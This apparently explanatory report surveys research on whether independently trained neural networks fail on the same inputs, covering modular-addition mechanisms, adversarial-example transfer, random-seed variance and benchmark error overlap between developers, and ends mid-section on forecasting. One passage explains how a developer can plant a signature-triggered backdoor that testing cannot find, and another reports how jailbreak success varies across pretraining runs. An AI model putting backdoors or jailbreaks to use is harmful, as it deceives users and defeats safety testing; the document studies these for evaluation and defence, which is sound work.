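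Two networks can agree on every possible input and still work differently, as Quicksort and Mergesort do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Hours on a 12-hour clock add in a similar way, so three hours after 10 is 1. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that answered all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions correctly, and concluded that they used different methods.

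Both networks represent each number as a point on a circle. The method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock adds the two angles and reads off the result. The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. If w is the angle between successive numbers, the two methods give each candidate answer c a score of

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

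Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. But the extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so the signal there is weak and easy to misread. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but for the pairs that come closest the factor drops to about 0.027.

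The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of questions right, and none for certain differences between a and b. The Clock network's accuracy with one circle didn't depend on that difference. With three circles each, the Pizza network scored 91.4% and the Clock network 100%. As with the two toy multiplying machines, damaging the networks revealed a difference that ordinary use could not. Compressing a network or training it further also changes its internal workings, so two networks that match beforehand may not match afterwards.

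Researchers disagree about how to interpret the Clock and Pizza results. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues analysed whole groups of neurons in hundreds of networks with the two designs. They found nearly the same pattern in both designs, a disc like the one in the Pizza method, even in the original Clock network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method common to both designs, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates and the groups together single one out. These findings weaken the claim that the networks use unrelated algorithms, but they don't invalidate the damage experiment, because networks that share a general method can still get different sums wrong when they lose part of it.

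Looking inside a network might reveal its method when its behaviour doesn't. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried this on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, and an average of about 536 ways to read each part as a sequence of logical steps. All of these readings met the field's usual standards. The number of valid readings fell as networks were given more functions to compute at once, up to about four functions. Larger networks had more readings. The networks are tiny, and many of the readings may make identical predictions, in which case an engineer could use any of them.

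A simplified copy of a network can also match it on ordinary inputs for the wrong reason. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a copy of a network that computes absolute values, which turn −3 into 3. One input made up about 5% of the copy's training data, and the copy developed a special component for it that the original doesn't have. Olah warns that such a copy may behave differently off-distribution. Training the copy to match both the original's output and how that output changes with the input largely removed the extra component. Olah calls the results very preliminary.

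### What makes separate networks alike

Training can therefore produce many different solutions, but they aren't equally likely. Which one a network learns depends partly on its design. The Clock method requires multiplication, which a network can do with attention, the mechanism that lets one part of an input control how much weight another part gets. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. But design didn't fully determine the result, as only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all, and the rest used other patterns, including lines and three-dimensional curves.

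Training methods also tend to find simple solutions, such as those with small weights. Suppose a model adds up two cues, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in training both cues always equal the right answer. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, but gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero always ends at 0.5 and 0.5, the solution with the smallest weights. If the second cue later drops to zero, all models trained this way will give half the right answer, because training led them to the same weights out of the many that fit the data.

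Random starting weights weaken this effect. In the same example, weights that start at 0.6 and −0.2 end at 0.9 and 0.1, because each step changes both weights equally. That model's output falls by only a tenth when the second cue disappears. The preference for small weights doesn't guarantee similar failures in larger networks either. D'Amour and colleagues' two random-feature networks also use the smallest weights that fit when they have more neurons than training examples, yet they have different weak points.

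The strongest evidence that separate networks share weaknesses comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. An attacker works out which small changes to the pixels would most increase one network's error, then makes them. The same changes often fool a network that someone else trained separately, which would rarely happen if each network's failures were arbitrary.

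Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks share weaknesses because they learn the same fragile cues. With labels y of +1 or −1, they call a cue f(x) useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change δ that an attacker may make:

Useful: E[y·f(x)] > 0

Robustly useful: E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

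For example, a faint pattern might have a strength of +0.01 in almost every photograph of a cat and −0.01 in almost every photograph of a dog. The pattern predicts the label very well, but a change of 0.02 in its strength reverses its sign.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs from ten classes and altered each one slightly so that a network would assign it to a different, randomly chosen class. They then labelled each photograph with that class, so the labels looked wrong to people. Yet new networks trained on these photographs got 63.3% of ordinary test photographs right, when guessing would get 10%. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

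Ilyas and colleagues also compared five network designs. Adversarial examples for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the altered photographs. Shared cues would produce this pattern, although five designs are a small sample. Some weaknesses are particular to one network, however. The paper cites work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network learns nothing useful from them.

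Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) later changed the suspected cause directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to represent more classes than the networks had internal dimensions, so the classes had to overlap and a change aimed at one also affected others. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When related inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern linked all the inputs, nearly every network had the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

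In this task, the structure of the data determined whether separate training runs shared weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two networks whose internal arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks, so networks can have very different weights and still fail alike. They also found similar arrangements across seeds in image classifiers, but the transfer rates come from the small networks.

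More recent work suggests that shared fragile cues are only part of the explanation. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples for ordinary image networks transfer less well between different designs, but can transfer strongly between close relatives, such as small and large versions of one design. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found weak transfer between ordinary networks, but stronger transfer between networks trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. Such training discourages reliance on fragile cues, so the remaining weaknesses must have another source. *Defense That Attacks* suggests that these networks all rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. Making each network more reliable can make the remaining failures more alike, as debugging several programs on the same tests can.

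Transfer also depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studies networks that detect fake images of people. A shared underlying design mattered more for transfer with one attack method, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more with another. Two detectors can therefore seem to have separate weaknesses under one attack and common ones under another. Adversarial examples are made deliberately, so their transfer rates don't show how often two networks will fail together in snow or on photographs from a new camera.

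### Differences that testing cannot find

More tests will often reveal a difference between two models, but some differences escape every test of a given kind. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example from number theory. Fermat's test for prime numbers picks a number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime n passes. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every value of a, because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its factors, all divide 560. Repeating Fermat's test will therefore never show that 561 is not prime, though other tests can. ARC hopes to prove that an efficient test always exists for telling distinct mechanisms apart, but it puts the chance of a true and sufficiently strong theorem at only about 20%.

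Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest developer can make an altered model differ from the original in a way that no feasible amount of testing will find. The developer adds a component to an ordinary model that checks for a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The signature is hidden in fine details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values. The model gives the answer the developer wants if the signature is present, and its usual answer otherwise.

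A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and altered models differ. If a random input has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a tester trying a billion inputs a second would need about 10²² years on average to find one. The developer, who has the key, can add a signature to almost any input in a moment. The models therefore match on every input that testers can realistically find, even though they differ on some signed inputs.

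The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures in a reasonable time. A person who reads the altered model's code might notice the component that checks them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe another backdoor for networks with random features, which are similar to those that D'Amour and colleagues analysed. Under a further cryptographic assumption, this backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. Both results rule out any general guarantee from testing alone, but they concern deliberate sabotage and don't imply that ordinary training produces such differences by accident.

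## What changes when only the random seed changes

To find out how much training leaves to chance, researchers train the same model several times and change only the random seed, which controls random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the resulting models fail on different inputs, their shared design and data don't fully determine where they fail.

### A hundred copies of one text classifier

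In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained a classifier 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Every copy started from the same pretrained version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

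All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test of 9,815 items, and they mostly failed on the same items. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the items. If two copies each fail on 16% of items and their answers differ on only 6.9%, they must both fail on at least 12.5%, compared with 2.6% if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures is therefore at least 0.74. There were 526 items that all 100 copies got wrong, partly because some of the official answers are questionable.

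The copies differed much more on a stress test of unusual sentence pairs. Classifiers trained on this data tend to learn a crude rule that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all of the second's words. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the copies' accuracy on the ordinary test and on three kinds of pair where the rule gives the wrong answer.

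| Kind of item | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The random seed had a large effect on results for the swapped sentences and almost none for the passive ones. Nearly every copy wrongly labeled "the senators were helped by the managers" as implying that the senators helped the managers. An underspecified training procedure can therefore still produce models that all share some faults.

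*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues of the same 100 copies. The copies fell into two groups, one that used sentence structure and one that mostly relied on which words were present. The groups also occupied separate basins, regions of possible weights where training error is low, with higher error in between. Once training enters one basin, further small adjustments are unlikely to move the model to the other.

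Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, saw a similar split in networks that judge whether two shapes are the same. With one design, four of five seeds gave almost perfect accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of shapes, and the fifth did much worse. With another, two of five did much worse. They found no such split in the other combinations of design and training data they tried, so one can't assume that seeds always produce distinct groups.

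### Lucky scores and real differences

Some differences between seeds are only noise from a limited number of test items. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times to sort photographs into ten classes. Accuracy on the 10,000 test photographs averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points between runs, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so nearly all their advantage was luck.

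A formula shows how much variation luck should produce. Let θᵢ be the share of runs that fail on photograph i, and suppose that a run's failure on one photograph doesn't affect its chance of failing on another. With n photographs, the variance of the test score is then

(1/n²) × [θ₁(1−θ₁) + θ₂(1−θ₂) + … + θₙ(1−θₙ)]

For Jordan's photographs, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Since variances add, the real differences in accuracy between runs have a standard deviation of only √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points.

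Here θ is the difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model, with training runs in place of programming teams. Runs with separately drawn seeds are independent samples from the same procedure, so the model's formula applies directly, and two runs both fail at a rate of E[θ²].

Jordan also gives a short proof of a result by Jiang and colleagues that links disagreement to accuracy. Suppose that the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that if 30% of them call certain photographs cats, 30% of those photographs really show cats. Two runs then disagree, on average, exactly as often as one run fails. With only two classes, they disagree when exactly one of them fails, so

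2(E[θ] − E[θ²]) = E[θ], and therefore E[θ²] = E[θ]/2

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed share half their failures. If each fails on 10% of inputs, both fail on the same 5%, which is five times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

The differences between runs grow when the inputs change. Jordan trained 1,000 larger networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After removing the noise, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. At that spread, a group of 50 runs would typically include two that differ by more than a point on the sketches. Jordan doesn't know why the spread grows.

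Seeds can also matter on ordinary inputs if training is unstable. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, always starting from the same pretrained weights. The real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs, on altered versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

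| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the wide spread on pixelated photographs, because accuracy on ObjectNet was nearly as low and varied far less. A copy's rank on the ordinary test also didn't reliably predict its rank on the altered photographs. A much larger classifier, first trained on about 300 million images, varied less on pixelated photographs (0.8 points) but more on photographs with altered contrast (1.9 points).

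On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. Much of this increase reflects lower accuracy. The copies failed on 24.1% of ordinary photographs and 74.1% of ObjectNet photographs, so the disagreement rate was about two-thirds of the failure rate on both. If that ratio had stayed the same, the copies would have disagreed on 49% of ObjectNet photographs, and lower accuracy would account for nearly the whole increase.

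Lower accuracy explains less of the rise in disagreement under a different baseline, which assumes that two copies fail independently and never give the same wrong answer. Such copies would disagree whenever they weren't both right, which would be on 42% of ordinary photographs and 93% of ObjectNet ones. The actual disagreement rate was 38% of this baseline on ordinary photographs and 55% on ObjectNet. If the ratio had stayed at 38%, the copies would have disagreed on 35% of ObjectNet photographs, so lower accuracy would explain slightly more than half of the rise. The choice of objects also matters, since the copies already disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs from the classes that ObjectNet covers.

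The copies still gave the same answer for 49% of the photographs in ObjectNet, although each was right on only 26%. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer for at least 23%, which is nearly a third of each copy's failures. Copies that guessed at random would rarely agree on a wrong answer, because there are so many classes to choose from.

### Eye scans from an unfamiliar camera

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models shared their pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights for the final stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth.

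The ten models' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The new camera supplied only 287 photographs, while the standard test had 3,712, but even allowing for the smaller sample, chance would produce such a large difference in spread less than 1% of the time.

D'Amour and colleagues also compared the disease probabilities from two of the models. Both models' probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well for the four familiar cameras, but one model's matched it markedly better than the other's for the new camera. If a clinic refers every patient whose probability exceeds a fixed limit, it could refer similar numbers of patients with either model until it starts using the new camera, and quite different numbers afterwards.

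A similar experiment on skin conditions gives weaker evidence. The accuracy of ten models seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall, but only one of the four skin types examined showed variation that was unlikely to be sampling noise (p = 0.03). With four groups, there is about an 11% chance that at least one would reach that level by luck.

Variation between seeds also complicates comparisons between training methods. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results from medical-imaging studies in which scores between 0 and 1 had standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.024 across seeds. For models that outline organs or tumours, they then added this variation to the usual standard error of the difference between methods A and B:

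SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here s is the variation in a method's score from case to case, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, n is the number of test cases, and δ is the standard deviation of a method's score across seeds. A larger test shrinks only the term divided by n. If δ is 0.01 for both methods, the standard error can't fall below 0.014. Even with unlimited test cases, a method that scores 0.01 higher would have about a 24% chance of being worse on average over seeds.

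The calculation may exaggerate the effect of the seed. The test sets behind the estimates of δ had only 16 to 188 cases, and Jordan's analysis implies that some of the variation on such small tests is noise that would disappear with more cases. Sanchez and colleagues also expect less variation on larger tests. The problem concerns the comparison of methods, but a hospital choosing between two finished models can test those two.

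### When unfamiliar inputs add little variation

The seed doesn't always matter more off-distribution. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from a new camera. They trained each model at least three times. With two datasets excluded, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.0 points on familiar inputs and 2.6 on unfamiliar ones, which they consider comparable.

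Koh and colleagues suggest that results vary less between seeds because each dataset includes training examples from several sources, such as different hospitals, and because they selected models using data from yet another source. Both steps favor models that cope with a change of source, which rules out some models that would pass an ordinary test. If this explanation is right, developers can reduce the variation between seeds by collecting more varied data.

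The spread between runs can be large even when it is similar on familiar and new data. For models that look for tumours in tissue slides, the standard deviation was 5.2 points on slides from familiar hospitals and 6.4 points on slides from a new hospital. In one of the two datasets that Koh and colleagues left out, where models detect abusive online comments, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy but 3.6 points for accuracy on comments about the worst-served demographic group. Koh and colleagues attribute such increases to the smaller number of examples, which does make scores noisier. But a developer who cares about that group still can't use average accuracy to judge how a particular run treats it.

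These results concern only overall scores. Three runs could score the same at the new hospital and fail on different slides, as the ResNet-50 copies did on ObjectNet photographs.

### Guarantees that depend on the seed

Seeds can greatly affect properties that training doesn't directly reward. Le and Cao (2026) studied one such property, certified local robustness, in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. A network is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no change to the pixels within a given limit will alter the network's answer.

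Le and Cao trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy averaged about 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. They then tried to certify each network's robustness on 100 images. At the limit where results varied most between seeds, the average network was certifiably robust on 54% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks trained to detect frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

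On the digits, networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other half, with a correlation above 0.96. Most of the variation on the digits therefore reflects real differences between networks, unlike the lucky scores that Jordan found. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.31, so choosing the best seed on one set of images gives much less assurance that it will do well on another.

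Two features of the experiment make it harder to interpret. The program had five minutes for each proof, and running out of time doesn't show that a harmful change exists, because some networks may be harder to analyse. Le and Cao also stopped training each network once it reached a chosen accuracy on the test images, so the networks may differ in training time as well as seed.

### One hundred and fifty language models

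Most of the models in these experiments shared a pretraining run and differed only in later training. D'Amour and colleagues varied both stages. They pretrained BERT five times and trained each resulting model 20 times to rate the similarity of two sentences. All 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. But they differed in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the pretraining run accounted for part of the difference.

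In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of experiment to models trained to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps such a request in text meant to make the model comply. Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that fails on the same jailbreaks.

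Chang and colleagues started from 75 openly available models with 1 billion parameters each. The models covered 25 data recipes, or ways of selecting and filtering the pretraining text, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. Each model then went through the same later training, including safety training, in two separate runs with different seeds, which produced 150 models. The seed for this later training changed only the order of the examples.

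Each model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. This gave each model a failure rate for every prompt, and Chang and colleagues correlated these rates between models.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues estimated each model's reliability, which is how well its list would correlate with a second list from the same model. They then divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if both reliabilities are 0.95 and the observed correlation is 0.77, the corrected correlation is 0.77/0.95 ≈ 0.81.

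| What two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. The drop between pretraining runs was similar for models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and for 1-billion-parameter models after Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with other public data.

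The automatic judge is the weakest part of the study. It counted 53% of answers as failures to refuse, but an audit suggested the true figure was about 28%. Models from one pretraining run often give nearly identical answers, so a judge that repeats its errors on them could make the models look more similar than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. On those answers, sharing a pretraining run raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156 using the human labels and by 0.203 using the judge's. The uncertainty interval for the 0.156 figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect appears real, but its size is less certain.

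### Running the same seed again

Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed did not fully reproduce the model's failures, which suggests that the seed alone does not determine them. Chang and colleagues repeated one model's pretraining twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. After safety training, models from the original run and the two reruns correlated at 0.844 on average. For this data recipe, that is closer to the correlation between models with different pretraining seeds (0.814) than to that between models from a single pretraining run (0.985).

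The small rounding differences that can arise between two copies of a model also arise between reruns, and training can greatly magnify them. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much variation between image classifiers as changing the whole seed, if training lasts long enough.

The two reruns used the same type of equipment and software, yet they correlated with each other at 0.851, hardly more than with the original. Different hardware was therefore not the main reason the reruns differed from the original. Chang and colleagues also trained models that shared only the starting weights or only the data order with another run. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 for runs that shared neither.

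A developer who loses a language model's weights can't get the same model back by repeating the run with the same seed, at least with ordinary software, and would have to test the new model again.

### How often a model fails and where

With a correlation of 0.811 between pretraining runs, most of the pattern is common to all the models, but the rest is distinctive enough to identify the run.

Suppose the variation in a model's failure rates across prompts is the sum of four unrelated parts: one that all 150 models share, one from the data recipe, one from the pretraining run and one from the later seed. The correlation between two models is then the share of the variation that comes from the parts they have in common. Models with different recipes have only the first part in common, and their correlation is 0.779, so that part makes up 0.779 of the variation. Sharing a recipe raises the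 correlation to 0.811, so the recipe accounts for 0.032. Sharing a pretraining run as well raises it to 0.984, so the run accounts for 0.173.

The table sets these shares beside Chang and colleagues' analysis of a separate quantity, each model's average failure rate over all prompts.

| Source of variation | Which prompts a model fails on | How often it fails overall |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all models | 78% | does not apply |
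| Data recipe | 3% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 17% | 32% |
| Later training seed | 2% | 19% |

The data recipe has a large influence on how often a model fails but very little on where it fails. The figures for overall failure are imprecise, however, and the 49% for data recipes has an uncertainty range of 12% to 70%.

One model's worst prompts are usually bad for other models too. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts on which a model failed most often and tried them on other models. A model from the same pretraining run failed on them 99% as often, one from another run on the same data 93% as often, and one with a different data recipe 92% as often. All the models had the same design and safety training, so the overlap in failures may come from those as well as from the prompts themselves.

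Differences between pretraining runs matter more when testers need exact results. When one model failed on a prompt at least 90% of the time, another model from the same pretraining run also failed that often in 75% of cases, compared with 61% for a model from a different run on the same data. Chang and colleagues also ranked 91 jailbreak methods by success rate for some of the prompts. The same method was most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from one pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A developer who blocks only the most successful method found on one run may therefore miss the most successful method on the next.

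A model's pattern of failures can also identify which pretraining run it came from. Chang and colleagues took one of the two models from each of the 75 pretraining runs and searched the other 75 models for the most similar list of failure rates. The closest match was the other model from the same run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar pretraining run was much harder. It succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 expected from guessing.

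Overall failure rates also vary enough between runs to mislead people who compare training data. When Chang and colleagues compared one model from each of two data recipes, the recipe with the higher average failure rate produced the model with the lower failure rate 23% of the time. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduced the standard error of a recipe's failure rate from 3.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

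### Whether larger models become more alike

The models in the refusal study are small by the standards of 2026, and there is some evidence that size makes separate runs more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five pretraining seeds for each size. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Fehlauer and colleagues measured the difference between two models' probabilities, p and q, by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

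KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)]

The sum runs over all possible next pieces s. It is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they differ.

The similarity between models with different seeds rose and fell during training. For about the first 16 steps, they all gave nearly equal probability to every word. By step 256, they had learned how common each word is and had become very similar. Then they began to use the preceding text, each in its own way, and quickly grew apart until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended up about as different as they had been at the start. The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the models were growing apart.

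Models with different seeds agreed closely on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and rare words. On rare words, they finished training further apart than they began. This pattern suggests that models agree least where they have had the fewest examples, although rare words are not off-distribution, since they occur in the training data.

Chang and colleagues' results don't show whether this trend extends to refusals. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The lower figure for the largest models is consistent with slow convergence, but three sizes are too few to establish it. Repeating the study with much larger models would take a lot of computing time. In an experiment by Madaan and colleagues, which Chang and colleagues cite, ten models of 7 billion parameters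 were trained, and each pretraining run took about 15,000 hours on a single high-end chip.

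## Whether models from different developers make the same mistakes

Two pretraining runs at one company can share a design and a data recipe, but rival companies choose these separately, so one might expect their models to fail on different inputs. Two large comparisons seem to contradict each other. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on MMLU and found that pairs gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions both got wrong, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) examined MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options. Pairs of leading models gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions.

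### How both findings can hold

The two percentages have different denominators. Kim and colleagues count only the questions that both models get wrong, while Yang and Wang count every question. Suppose two models each get 300 of 1,000 ten-option questions wrong, including 180 that both get wrong. The last column shows what would happen if they failed independently and picked wrong answers at random.

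| Outcome | Same answer? | Questions | Questions if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Yes | 580 | 490 |
| One right, one wrong | No | 240 | 420 |
| Both wrong, same answer | Yes | 108 | 10 |
| Both wrong, different answers | No | 72 | 80 |

The models give the same wrong answer on 108 of their 180 shared failures, or 60%. They give different answers on 240 + 72 = 312 of the 1,000 questions, or 31%. Both findings can therefore describe the same pair.

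Independent models would disagree on 500 questions, so these two, which disagree on 31%, are much more alike than chance would make them. With ten options per question, two equally accurate models that fail independently disagree more than 38% of the time unless both score above about 78%. Most of the disagreement that Yang and Wang report is therefore compatible with strongly correlated failures. The disagreement still matters to users because each model in the example gets 120 questions right that the other gets wrong.

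Yang and Wang attribute the disagreement to systematic differences in how models reason, because the prompts were fixed and the models did not choose their answers at random. But their leading group includes every model that scores above 60%, and a model scoring 65% must disagree with one scoring 80% on at least 15% of questions. Chance in training also produces disagreement. The 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs.

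More recent models show the same mixture of overlap and difference. KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks* reports results on 223 professional tasks, such as analysing an acquisition, where a model must first recognise what kind of problem it faces. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 47, and both passed 26. That overlap is about twice the 13 tasks expected if the models' results were independent, although KWBench stresses how small it is. The correlation between the two models' failures is 0.32, almost the same as for systems A and B in the first example of this report.

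Noise could explain some of the low overlap, because if a model passes some tasks only by luck, its passes will overlap less with another model's. KWBench wrongly rules this out, arguing that noise would make the top models pass the same tasks. Running each model several times on every task would show how much of the difference is stable.

### Accuracy and agreement

Among the 71 models that Kim and colleagues studied, more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers. According to their regression, two models of average accuracy from different developers give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points.

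Accuracy matters less in their other collection, which covers 349 models and has the same number of questions as MMLU-Pro. The same increase in accuracy raises agreement there from 40% to 45%. Sharing a developer adds 7 points, and sharing a base architecture adds 8.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with their own measure, called CAPA and written κₚ. It uses the formula for error consistency but defines observed and expected agreement differently. Observed agreement on a question is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. For options o, this is the sum of p₁(o)p₂(o), which they average over all questions. Expected agreement is

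p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

where p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the right option. The second term assumes that independent models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose each question has four options, and A and B each put all their probability on the answer they give. They agree on 840 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so observed agreement is 0.864. Expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 ≈ 0.813, so κₚ is 0.27, compared with an error consistency of 0.33.

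Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. On MMLU-Pro, it rose in all 14 subjects.

Greater confidence could explain part of this trend. Suppose two identical models always give the right option a probability of 0.6 and split the rest evenly among the others. Observed and expected agreement are then equal, so κₚ is 0 even though the models are the same. More accurate models tend to be more confident, which can raise κₚ without making their mistakes more alike. But Goel and colleagues found a similar trend when they used only each model's chosen answer, so confidence can't explain all of it. One alternative measure, which compares the full sets of probabilities without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear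 trend.

All 130 models are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the trend may not have continued.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Models can also share errors on questions about real events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. A model's error is its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a forecast of 0.7 for an event that happened has an error of −0.3.

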